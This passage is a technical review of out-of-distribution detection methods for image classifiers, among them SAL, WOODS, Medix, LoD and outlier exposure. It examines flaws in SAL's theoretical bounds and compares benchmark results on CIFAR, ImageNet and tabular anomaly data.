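Let $e_{\text{in}}$ be the share of wild ID inputs that the filter wrongly selects and $e_{\text{out}}$ the share of wild outliers that it fails to select. There are $n$ labelled ID inputs and $m$ wild inputs, and the ID classifier has $d$ weights. The theorems also use these quantities:

- $R^*$ is the lowest average loss on the ID distribution that any choice of weights achieves.
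- $\beta$ measures smoothness. Moving the weights by a distance $c$ changes any gradient by at most $\beta c$.
- $M'$ is an upper limit on the filtering score.
- $\zeta$ is the gradient discrepancy. For every classifier with an average ID loss of at most some $\gamma>R^*$, the average gradients on ID data and on wild data, using predicted labels, must be more than $\zeta$ apart.
- $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that splits $\zeta$ between two parts of the proof.

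Theorem 1 assumes that $(1-\eta)^2\zeta^2>8\beta R^*$ and that $n$ and $m$ are large enough, which means at least proportional to $d$. With probability at least 0.9,

$$e_{\text{in}}\le\frac{8\beta R^*}{T}+O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\right),$$

$$e_{\text{out}}\le\delta(T)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi^2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\max\{d,\Delta^2/\pi^2\}}{\pi^2(1-\pi)m}}\right),$$

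for thresholds $T$ between 0 and $0.9M'$, where

$$\delta(T)=\frac{\max\{0,\,1-\Delta/\pi\}}{1-T/M'},\qquad \Delta=0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2-8\beta R^*.$$

The $O(\cdot)$ terms omit constants and vanish with unlimited data. Intuitively, a small ID loss means ID gradients have small norms, so outliers must account for most of the discrepancy.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which $\delta(T)$ is small. If $\Delta\ge(1-\varepsilon)\pi$, then $\delta(T)\le\varepsilon/(1-T/M')$. It is zero, for a suitable $\eta$, if

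$$\zeta\ge2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*}+1.011\sqrt\pi.$$

With $R^*=0$ and $\pi=0.1$, this requires $\zeta$ to be at least $1.011\times0.316\approx0.32$.

Theorem 3 covers the detector $\hat g$ trained on the candidates. Let $R(g)$ be a detector's average loss on ID data plus its average loss on outliers, $L$ the largest possible loss on one input and $d'$ the number of weights in the detector. With somewhat larger samples and $T<0.9M'\min\{1,\Delta/\pi\}$, with probability at least 0.89,

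$$R(\hat g)\le\min_gR(g)+\frac{3.5L\,\delta(T)}{1-\delta(T)}+\frac{9(1-\pi)L\beta R^*}{\pi(1-\delta(T))T}+S,$$

where the sampling error $S$ is of order

$$\frac{L\max\{\sqrt d,\sqrt{d'},\Delta\}}{\min\{\pi,\Delta\}}\cdot\frac{1+T}{T}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{(1-\pi)m}}\right).$$

If $R^*$ and $\delta(T)$ are both zero, the detector approaches the best one in its class as the sample sizes grow; otherwise, an error remains. With $\pi=0.1$ and $\delta(T)=0$, the term containing $R^*$ is $81L\beta R^*/T$, so even a small ID loss can make the bound too loose to be useful.

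### A problem with the discrepancy condition

A fixed requirement such as $\zeta\ge0.32$ cannot be right for every loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every gradient, and therefore $\zeta$, by ten, but it does not change which classifier is best or how the filter ranks inputs. When $R^*=0$, rescaling the loss is enough to satisfy the condition.

The error is in the proof of Theorem 1. One step divides the filtering score by $M'$, so that the score lies between 0 and 1, but doesn't divide the lower bound on the score's average. This is only valid if $M'\le1$, which by the definition of $M'$ means that no gradient has a norm above 0.71.

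But then $\zeta$ cannot reach 0.32. A share $1-\pi$ of the wild data follows the ID distribution, so the average wild gradient differs from the average ID gradient by $\pi$ times the difference between the average outlier and ID gradients. With $\pi=0.1$, $\zeta$ is therefore at most $0.1\times2\times0.71\approx0.14$.

Dividing both quantities by $M'$ fixes the step but makes the theorem much weaker. With $R^*=0$ and $\pi=0.1$, $\delta(T)$ is then at least 0.9, so the bound holds even if the filter misses 90% of outliers.

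A different argument gives a better result. If ID gradients are zero and the average outlier gradient has length $a$, the outliers' average score along $v$ is at least $a^2$. If $a^2$ is 80% of the maximum score and $T$ is 20% of it, the filter misses at most a quarter of the outliers. A useful guarantee therefore looks possible, but only if the outlier gradients are consistently long and point in similar directions.

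Du and colleagues checked their condition on real networks. At $\pi=0.5$, for instance, they measured a $\zeta$ of 2.49, above the required 0.71. However, a discrepancy that large implies $M'$ is at least 12, so the faulty step does not apply to those networks.

### The other assumptions

The discrepancy must also hold for every classifier with a low ID loss, which rules out many flexible networks. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 plus thousands of house numbers labelled "truck" could classify ID images well and still assign "truck" a probability of almost one for every house number. Its gradients on house numbers would then be close to zero. If the class of networks includes this one, $\zeta$ is close to zero too. A weaker assumption would do, because the proof needs the discrepancy only for the network that SAL trains, but that network's predictions on outliers must still not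 be too confident.

Du and colleagues also assume smoothness, which they justify for networks with smooth activation functions and bounded weights. But the Wide ResNet in their experiments uses ReLU activations, which are not smooth at zero.

They also argue that $R^*$ is close to zero for large networks. However, $R^*$ concerns new ID images, and their CIFAR-100 classifiers misclassify about 26% of those. The loss on each misclassified image is at least $\log2\approx0.69$, so the classifiers' average loss is at least 0.18. Other weights may achieve a lower loss, but if $R^*$ were 0.18 and $\beta$ were 1, the required $\zeta$ at $\pi=0.1$ would rise from 0.32 to 2.7.

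Even without these problems, the bounds are too loose to be useful at the sample sizes used. The network has about 2.2 million weights and $n$ is 25,000, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 9.4. The bound on $e_{\text{out}}$ divides this by $\pi=0.1$, which gives 94, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Counting only the 12,800 weights of the final layer still gives 7.2.

These figures leave out the hidden constants, but one condition in the proof has explicit constants. It requires

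$$\frac{\eta\zeta}{100}\ge B\sqrt{\frac{2\log200}{n}},$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the length of a gradient. Since $\zeta$ is at most $2\pi B$, the proof needs at least 2.6 million labelled ID images when $\pi=0.1$, however few weights the network has. The same condition applies to the wild data.

The success probability of 0.9 is a smaller issue. The proof fixes it in advance, so it does not rise with more data, but choosing a higher value would mainly require larger samples.

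### Results on CIFAR

Du and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-100 training set, 25,000 images, as labelled ID data. They mixed the other half with outliers to simulate wild data with $\pi=0.1$. They repeated this for five outlier datasets, each time testing on different images from the same dataset. The table gives the FPR95 in percent:

| Method | Places | Textures | Mean of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
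| Outlier exposure | 60.2 | 27.9 | 18.9 |
| Energy training | 54.7 | 37.3 | 19.7 |
| WOODS, energy version | 37.9 | 17.9 | 11.5 |
| WOODS, hinge version | 29.6 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| SAL | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

On house numbers and two sets of scene photographs, every method missed less than 4% of outliers. The best detector trained without wild data missed 43% on average.

The mixture puts OE at a disadvantage even with unlimited data. Suppose there are ten classes, and an ambiguous ID image has a likelihood ratio of 0 and a top class probability of 0.5, while an outlier has values of 12 and 0.9. With clean surrogates, the ideal OE scores are 0.50 for the ID image and 0.16 for the outlier. With wild data at $\pi=0.1$, they are 0.31 and 0.36, so the outlier looks more ID than the ID image. Energy training should avoid this because its ideal score depends only on $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$. It did no better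 here, so the ideal scores cannot explain the whole difference.

SAL's detector is much better than its filter. The filtering score alone, computed with the original ID classifier, missed 34% of test outliers, while the trained detector missed 1.9%. When the wild outliers were photographs of textures, the filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID inputs and failed to select 30% of the outliers. About a third of its candidates were therefore ID images, yet the detector missed only 5.7% of test outliers.

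### Unseen and near outliers

Results are worse when the wild outliers come from a different source than the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Du and colleagues also trained on a wild mixture whose outliers were general web images, then tested on the usual five datasets. The mean FPR95, in percent, was:

| Method | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 7.4 | 17.9 |
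| WOODS, energy version | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 |

SAL still came out ahead, but its miss rate rose tenfold. (Training for the different-source test was also half as long.)

CIFAR-100 is harder. SAL missed 43% of resized Tiny ImageNet photographs when the wild outliers were cropped ones, and 19% of cropped photographs when the wild outliers were resized. With web images as the wild outliers, Katz-Samuels and colleagues found that the energy version of WOODS missed an average of 54% of outliers across the five usual datasets, against 11.5% when the sources matched. But it also missed 56% of new web images, so the change of source is not the only difficulty. Web images are more varied than photographs of textures or house numbers, which makes them harder to learn from the same mixture.

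Near-OOD data are hard to detect even when the wild and test outliers come from the same source. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 images as both wild and test outliers, SAL missed 25% of the test outliers and WOODS missed 39%. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes served as ID data and the other half as outliers, SAL missed 30% and WOODS 41%.

### Filtering with medians

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, replace SAL's singular vector with a median, because a few extreme values hardly move a median. Their method takes the median of the wild gradients separately for each coordinate and measures its distance from the average ID gradient. It then calculates how much removing each input on its own would shrink this distance, removes the inputs that would shrink it most, and repeats until further removals make little difference. The removed inputs become the candidate outliers.

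Because the median is robust, the filter also loses some useful information. In any one coordinate, removing an input above the median shifts the median by the same amount however far above it the input lies. An extreme gradient therefore counts no more than a slightly unusual one in the same direction.

The theory concerns an ideal filter that knows how many wild inputs are ID. It keeps the set of that size whose median gradient is closest to the ID average. For $\pi\le\frac12$, and with a probability of at least $1-p$ for each bound,

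$$e_{\text{in}}\le\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\frac{2}{(1-\pi)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2m}},$$

$$e_{\text{out}}\le\frac{1-\pi}{2\pi}+2d\,e^{-(D-\varepsilon)^2/2\sigma^2}+\frac{2}{\pi^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/p)}{2m}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $D$ measures how far the average outlier gradient lies from the average ID gradient, $\sigma$ is the spread of the outlier gradients, and $\varepsilon$ allows for error in the median of the ID gradients.

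Neither bound improves on random selection. Keeping a random set of the right size wrongly removes a share $\pi$ of the ID inputs and leaves a share $1-\pi$ of the outliers. With $\pi=0.1$, these shares are 10% and 90%, while the first terms of the bounds are 11% and 450%. With $\pi=0.5$, both shares are 50%, and the first terms are 100% and 50%. The theorems also do not cover the step-by-step algorithm that Abbas and colleagues run, as they acknowledge.

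At $\pi=0.5$ on CIFAR-100, Abbas and colleagues' method had a mean FPR95 of 5.4%, compared with 6.7% for WOODS. They left SAL out of their main comparison, though Du and colleagues had reported figures for it averaging 1.4% at the same $\pi$. The settings differ slightly, because Du and colleagues fixed the share of outliers in every training batch, while Abbas and colleagues mixed outliers at random across the whole dataset.

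### Filtering by training loss

SAL's filter depends on a classifier trained without outliers. In *LoD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such a classifier tends to treat outliers as ID. They instead label every wild input as one extra class and train on these inputs together with the labelled ID data. The extra label is wrong only for wild ID inputs, where it conflicts with the labelled ID data, so these inputs tend to have a higher loss than wild outliers. The method averages each wild input's loss over training, splits the averages into two clusters and takes the low-loss cluster as candidate outliers. It then trains a detector as SAL does.

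This filter uses the ranking identity. If the ID and wild terms have equal weight, the ideal probability of the extra class at $x$ is

$$q(x)=\frac{(1-\pi)+\pi L(x)}{1+(1-\pi)+\pi L(x)},$$

which rises with the likelihood ratio $L(x)$. With $\pi=0.1$, the loss $-\log q(x)$ is 0.75 for an ID input with $L=0$, 0.39 for an outlier with $L=12$ and 0.01 for one with $L=1{,}000$. The filter can therefore find a house number that an ordinary classifier would confidently call a truck.

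Clustering removes the need to choose a threshold by hand, but it effectively sets one halfway between the two cluster centres. It also always produces two clusters, even if the wild data contain no outliers.

The method's theorem comes from research on learning with wrong labels, where networks often fit correctly labelled examples first. It considers two classes that follow normal distributions centred at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ has length 1, and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $R$ the largest possible loss and $N$ the number of wild inputs, then with high probability the average loss on wild ID inputs exceeds that on wild outliers by at least

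$$1-2e^{-\theta^\top v+\frac12\|\theta\|^2\sigma^2}-O\!\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The theorem covers an early phase of training in which the weights move a distance of at most 1. If the weights start at zero, the bound is at most $1-2/e\approx0.26$. The theorem also compares only average losses, so it does not show that clustering will put individual inputs in the right group.

### What filtering gains

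Filtering can make the ideal detector worse. If a fixed filter selects inputs with $\tau(x)>T$, the density of the candidates divided by the ID density is proportional to

$$\begin{cases}(1-\pi)+\pi L(x) & \text{if }\tau(x)>T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Among selected inputs, the ranking is the same as with unfiltered wild data. But the ideal detector gives every unselected input, including the outliers the filter missed, the highest possible ID score. In the texture experiment, a detector that learned this ratio exactly would miss about 30% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. SAL's detector missed only 5.7%, so it did not simply reproduce the filter's decisions. Networks tend to treat similar images alike, so training on the selected textures probably taught the detector to flag the others too.

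When data is limited, filtering helps by providing cleaner labels. In the same experiment, outliers made up 10% of the wild data but about 68% of the candidates. If the factor $1/\pi$ in the earlier error bounds still applied, it would fall from 10 to about 1.5. Filtering reduces the sampling error but introduces a bias that more data cannot remove.

This trade-off should favour filtering when outliers are rare and direct training when they are common. Geng and colleagues provide a good test. They used six CIFAR-10 classes as ID data and the other four as both wild and test outliers. The table gives the FPR95 in percent:

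| Method | $\pi=0.1$ | $\pi=0.5$ | $\pi=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 30.8 | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| Energy training | 38.4 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| WOODS | 32.3 | 17.9 | 12.8 |
| SAL | 13.0 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| LoD | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Direct training improved greatly as outliers became more common, while SAL hardly changed. At $\pi=0.1$ SAL missed far fewer outliers than energy training, but at $\pi=0.9$ it missed more than four times as many. This would be expected if SAL's filter kept missing the same kinds of outlier. LoD did best throughout, perhaps because its filter learns from the wild outliers. Its advantage was much smaller when Geng and colleagues split the classes of Tiny ImageNet in the same way. At $\pi=0.1$ on that dataset, LoD missed 47.6% of outliers and SAL missed 48.4%.

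Filtering poorly can be worse than not filtering. When Du and colleagues filtered by the length of a different gradient, which measures how far predictions are from uniform, the detector's mean FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 1.9% to 24%. With random labels in place of predicted ones, it rose to 57%. Both rates are worse than OE's 19% on the unfiltered mixture.

SAL and WOODS differ in their losses and training procedures as well as in filtering, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of filtering. Training SAL's detector on the same wild data with and without the filter would isolate this effect better.

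### When ID data change in deployment

All these methods assume that the ID part of the wild data looks like the labelled ID data. SCONE, which Bai, Canal and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops this assumption. It allows the wild data to include shifted ID inputs, such as trucks in fog, which the network should accept and classify correctly. The mixture becomes

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi_s-\pi_o)P_{\text{in}}+\pi_sP_{\text{shift}}+\pi_oP_{\text{out}},$$

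where $\pi_s$ is the share of shifted ID inputs and $\pi_o$ the share of outliers.

As with the night photographs earlier, the WOODS objective would reward a network for flagging trucks in fog along with outliers. SCONE adds a margin to WOODS by requiring the energy of most ID inputs to lie below some negative number instead of below zero. A slightly changed input can then have somewhat higher energy and still be accepted.

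The margin helps only if fog changes a truck's energy by less than the energy gap between trucks and outliers. We cannot confirm this from the unlabelled data, because the same mixture could come from foggy trucks that the network should accept or from a new kind of vehicle that it should flag. Distinguishing the two requires some labels or an assumption about which changes preserve an image's class.

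## How much the surrogate matters in experiments

Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so researchers cannot measure support coverage or ranking directly. They can instead train the same detector on different surrogates, or test one detector on several kinds of outlier, and see where it succeeds.

### The original outlier exposure study

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on eight datasets and fine-tuned a copy of each with OE. The surrogates for house numbers and CIFAR were web images from 80 Million Tiny Images. For Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene), they were photographs from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. The text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, averaged over eight to ten kinds of test outlier:

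| ID data | Without outliers | With OE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Every average improved, but some kinds of outlier benefited far more than others:

| ID data | Test outliers | Without outliers | With OE |
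|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Emojis and icons | 0.964 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.728 | 0.979 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 0.337 | 0.765 |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.865 |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 0.615 | 0.631 |

Surrogates may not have to resemble the test outliers. Training with natural photographs as surrogates helped a house-number classifier to reject emojis, although it already rejected them well enough without the photographs that there was little room for improvement.

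The two Places365 rows are more informative because they use the same network and the same surrogates. Training on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, helped the detector reject photographs of objects but hardly helped it reject new kinds of scene. The surrogates may have covered the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar scenes poorly, or the new scenes may look so much like the old ones that no surrogates would help. Training on a different set of scenes would have distinguished the two explanations.

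The surrogates raised the AUROC by only 0.003 when CIFAR-10 images were the outliers for CIFAR-100, although they probably covered the support of CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR datasets came from the web collection that supplied the surrogates, and removing the exact CIFAR images still leaves plenty of other cats and trucks in it. Such images may have been too rare among the surrogates to set the boundary. The collection also contains images of CIFAR-100's own classes, which train the network to treat those classes as outliers. The later comparison with OpenImages as the surrogate found no improvement on this pair.

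The poor result on Gaussian noise was partly due to the score. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the maximum softmax probability with the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's full output, the AUROC on the noise rose from 0.765 to 0.971. The network and the surrogates were the same in both cases, so poor coverage cannot fully explain the first result.

OE also helped a density model, PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10. Before OE, the model gave images of house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.158. Two epochs of fine-tuning against web images raised this to 0.758. For CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.685. A density score implicitly takes uniform noise as the outliers, so it makes sense that real images would be a better choice.

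### Swapping one surrogate for another

The same study compared several surrogates. ID images with added noise were useless, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern. Images from a generative network trained to produce outliers near the classifier's decision boundary helped slightly, raising the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the same classifier on web images then raised it to 0.972. Varied real images were therefore much more effective than images generated to lie near the boundary, although the generated images may have missed the boundary that mattered.

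Using CIFAR-10 as the surrogate for CIFAR-100 hardly improved on the plain classifier. The number of surrogate images can't explain this, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 web images worked almost as well as the much larger number they normally used.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as surrogates. The mean area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) was 0.785 with ten classes, 0.851 with 30 and 0.853 with 50, and adding more classes after that made almost no difference. The plain classifier had scored 0.592, and OE with web images 0.905. Each class has 500 training images, so adding classes also added images, which makes this weaker evidence for variety than it appears. The diverseMix experiment separates the two factors better, because it cut the number of classes but not the number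 of images.

A very different surrogate can work equally well. For film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with old books from Project Gutenberg changed the mean AUROC from 0.893 to 0.901. Both are broad collections of English prose with few film reviews, and that may have been sufficient.

House numbers are a very narrow surrogate. Training a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers doesn't teach it to flag a photograph of a classroom, which contains no large digits. This may be why, in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments with this surrogate, scores that included the classifier's confidence mostly beat the discriminator alone.

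Li, Lu and colleagues ran an even narrower experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). They trained a network on two ID classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, plus an outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. They then tested whether it could reject the other CIFAR-100 classes. It did well on bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice.

Many boundaries separate porcupines and keyboards from cups and skyscrapers, and some of them leave every small animal on the ID side. The network had no reason in training to prefer a tighter one. Li and colleagues conclude that an outlier class only works when the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers. That seems too strong as a general claim, because results from two surrogate classes are little evidence of how well thousands would work, and the 2018 results include large gains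 on outliers unlike the surrogates.

### Why a few outliers can be enough

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* reported in 2020 that classifiers trained with only 64 random photographs as outliers beat the best anomaly detectors of the time on an ImageNet benchmark. The paper suggests that each example outlier is unusually informative because images have structure at many scales.

A calculation shows how so few could be enough. Suppose the ID data and the network's features have narrowed the choice to 1,000 possible detectors. Call a detector bad if it misses at least 10% of web photographs. The chance that a given bad detector catches all of $n$ randomly chosen photographs is at most $0.9^n$, so the chance that at least one bad detector does so is at most $1000\times0.9^n$. With 110 photographs, this is below 1%. With a million possible detectors, 175 photographs would be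 enough to keep it below 1%.

The number of outliers required grows only with the logarithm of the number of detectors, so a good set of features can greatly reduce it. But this guarantees a low miss rate only on web photographs. The guarantee extends to other test outliers only if detectors that catch web photographs also catch those.

Detectors can also benefit from very few true outliers. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, tested 36 methods on 61 datasets in a benchmark called WSADBench. On tabular data, the median detector trained without labels had an AUPR of 0.365. With five labelled anomalies, PReNet, a network designed for scarce labels, reached 0.578, and LimiX, a general-purpose model pretrained on other tables, reached 0.641.

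Specialised methods mainly help when labels are very scarce. With 1% of the anomalies labelled, a specialised network called DevNet had an AUPR of 0.555, and CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had 0.521. With all of them labelled, DevNet reached 0.722 and CatBoost 0.883.

### Do pretrained features do the work?

With thousands of surrogates, training on outliers can help even without pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR networks had seen no other images before OE, and 5,000 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes still raised the AUPR from about 0.59 to 0.785. This result doesn't settle whether 64 images would be enough without pretraining, since a few outliers may be enough only when the network has already learned good features from a huge dataset.

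Shah's apple-leaf experiments give the sceptic more support. The networks started from ImageNet weights and learned five leaf conditions from 8,527 photographs. The 1,600 surrogates came from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. The table gives the AUROC:

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
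| Separate output per class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy training | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Outlier class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The second method uses no outliers. It replaces the softmax, which forces the class probabilities to sum to one, with an independent yes-or-no output for each condition. On flowers, this change accounts for most of the difference between the plain classifier and OE.

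Measuring the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest training images also did well without outliers, with an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers. For comparison, the paper reports a softmax AUROC of 0.415 in its table but 0.58 in its text. The plain classifier's features evidently already separated many flowers from leaves, but its softmax output did not reflect this.

But training with outliers also improved the features, since the same distance measure reached 0.98 after energy training. So pretraining explains a good part of the performance here, but not all of it.

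Most methods were also no better at telling cars from leaves than flowers from leaves, although a person would find cars much easier. Human judgements of "near" and "far" are a poor guide to choosing surrogates for a network.

Li and colleagues show more directly why good features are not enough. They measured the Mahalanobis distance in networks trained on ImageNet. This is an image's distance from the ID classes in feature space, adjusted for how widely the ID features spread in each direction. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but finding those directions required samples of the test outliers.

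The best directions also depended on the outliers. For one network, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual thousand, improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating coverage in the ranking sense, because the best ranking differed between two sets of outliers while the ID data and features stayed the same.

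### Known and unknown anomalies

Most image benchmarks do not control how test outliers differ from surrogates. Yao and colleagues controlled one aspect of this difference in WSADBench. They measured how far each kind of anomaly lay from the centre of the normal data, trained on some kinds and held out others for testing. They then increased the share of test anomalies that came from the held-out kinds.

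In one setting, the known anomalies were far from the normal data and the unknown ones were close to it. Specialised methods such as DevNet and PReNet did best when every test anomaly was of a known kind. As the share of unknown kinds rose, their performance fell sharply, and at moderate shares they already trailed CatBoost and the pretrained table models. On a dataset of metal nuts, DevNet gave high anomaly scores to the known kinds and scores near zero to the unknown ones.

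This resembles the Gaussian example with surrogates around 10 and test outliers around 3, where the surrogates were too distant to determine the cut-off. But the unknown anomalies may also have differed from the known ones in direction, as outliers around −3 do, which distance from the centre does not measure. The decline could therefore come from poor boundary coverage or from a different ranking.

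When the known anomalies were instead close to the normal data, the specialised methods performed worse from the start. This result compares methods within a setting, so it doesn't show whether near anomalies make better training examples than far ones.

GANomaly, which learns to reconstruct normal data, was less affected by new kinds of anomaly but usually much less accurate. In the setting where the unknown anomalies were far from the normal data, it improved as their share rose, presumably because they were easy to spot.

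### A subspace method from 2026

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RecOE, which learns two sets of directions in the network's feature space, one that reconstructs ID features well and one that reconstructs surrogate features well. An input's score is its reconstruction error under the surrogate directions minus its error under the ID directions. Like the likelihood ratio, this score compares how well the ID and surrogate models fit the input.

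With CIFAR-10 as ID data and Tiny ImageNet as the surrogate, mean FPR95 was 4.4% for RecOE, about 14% for OE, and 19.6% for Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers and applies the Mahalanobis distance to features rescaled to equal length.

However, OE's advantage over Mahalanobis++ comes entirely from two test sets of shrunken scene photographs, on which OE missed nothing. Tiny ImageNet images are also shrunken, so the network may have learned to recognise shrinking, as the POEM network for CIFAR-100 may have. On the other three test sets, OE missed 22.6% on average and Mahalanobis++ missed 20.9%. RecOE missed only 6.8% on those three, so its advantage does not depend on the shrunken images.

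With ImageNet as ID data and a large selection from ImageNet-21K as the surrogate, OE did worse than Mahalanobis++ on average, at 61.9% against 49.5%. RecOE did best, at 36.3%. The results for each test set, again as FPR95 in percent, include PFS, another method that trains with outliers:

| Test outliers | Mahalanobis++ (no outliers) | PFS | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 50.2 | 44.3 | 7.9 |
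| SUN (scenes) | 66.2 | 64.1 | 30.7 |
| Places (scenes) | 76.1 | 72.2 | 51.7 |
| Textures | 5.7 | 60.2 | 55.1 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise their method's near-OOD result, the average over the two scene datasets. Their far-OOD average, 31.5%, combines a very good result on iNaturalist with a very poor one on textures. RecOE detected 45% of the textures, while a detector trained without outliers detected 94%.

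The surrogates may explain both extremes. The iNaturalist test photographs show plants, and ImageNet-21K has many plant classes but much less that resembles a close-up of a striped or woven surface. RecOE's score may also make textures harder to detect, because a texture that neither set of directions reconstructs well gets a middling score, even if its ID error alone would be enough to detect it.

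The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the detectors without outliers used a classifier that got 68.7% of ImageNet images right, whereas RecOE's fine-tuned network got 75.7% right. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of RecOE that learns the two sets of directions but leaves the original network unchanged. It missed 46.8% of outliers and had an AUROC of 0.882, hardly better than Mahalanobis++, which missed 49.5% and had an AUROC of 0.881. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the network, through better features for detection, better classification or both.

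### What outlier exposure can cost

Li and colleagues also tested ordinary OE. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch and used TIN-597, a set of small ImageNet photographs, as the surrogate. OE improved detection on most of the six test sets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. It did not help with MNIST's handwritten digits.

One suggested explanation is that MNIST is too different from natural images. That difference alone can't be the reason, because in 2018 OE with web images raised a CIFAR-10 detector's AUROC on random black-and-white pixel noise from 0.799 to 0.998. The web images may have included more drawings, logos and text than ImageNet does, but this explanation is only a guess, since the two studies also trained their networks differently.

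The bigger concern is accuracy on ID classes in unfamiliar conditions. Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10 classes photographed for other datasets, and on CIFAR-10 images with added blur, fog and other corruptions. OE reduced accuracy by over 10%.

In theory, OE need not change which class has the highest probability, because its optimal output adds the same amount, $(1-i)/K$, to every class, where $i$ is the probability that the input is ID. But it can make the top class's lead very small. Suppose an image of a truck in fog has $i=0.05$ and, if it is ID, a 90% probability of being a truck. With ten classes, the optimal output is 0.14 for "truck" and about 0.096 for each other class. A network whose outputs are off by a few hundredths can easily rank the wrong class first.

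Accuracy on ordinary ID images also fell in this experiment, but that is not typical. In the 2018 study, fine-tuning with OE raised the CIFAR-10 error only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with OE from scratch lowered it to 4.26%. Shah's leaf classifier was about as accurate with OE as without it. Neither study measured accuracy on shifted images, so their results don't contradict the larger drop that Li and colleagues found on them.

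A broader surrogate could make this problem worse because it is more likely to include images that look like a foggy truck, and OE would train the network to be uncertain about those images.

### Test classes among the surrogates

A detector may do well on a benchmark only because the surrogates included the test outliers. Such overlap would be an advantage in a deployed detector, but we learn little from the result about how the detector would handle something new.

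Hendrycks and colleagues removed CIFAR images from the web collection and ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K, so no test image from those datasets appeared in training. But images of the same or similar kinds remained. The web collection still contains other images of pickup trucks, which are a CIFAR-100 class, and ImageNet-22K still contains close relatives of the removed classes, such as other breeds of dog. This may be why the AUROC for Tiny ImageNet reached 0.979 on other ImageNet classes.

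Shen and colleagues report no check for overlap between their surrogates and the test classes, so the iNaturalist result could reflect training on the same plants or their relatives. They also tried a narrower surrogate, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE no longer had a clear advantage over OE, as its FPR95 was lower (63.6% against 69.2%) but so was its AUROC (0.808 against 0.858). The ID data changed along with the surrogates, so we can't attribute this to the surrogate's narrower coverage alone.

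In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) trained classifiers on some kinds of bird, aircraft or butterfly and tested them on kinds they had held out. Their surrogates were web photographs, from which they removed all birds, aircraft and butterflies. One of the methods they tested, MixOE, trains on blends of an ID image and a surrogate, with the label blended in the same proportion.

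MixOE had an AUROC above 0.99 in all three cases, which is very high for near-OOD data. Shinohara and colleagues give no result for a classifier trained without outliers, so we don't know how much the surrogates contributed. If the surrogates did help, they can be useful even when none of them resembles the test outliers. Blending may create the missing examples near the boundary, since an image that is half sparrow and half bicycle is closer to a sparrow than any bicycle is.

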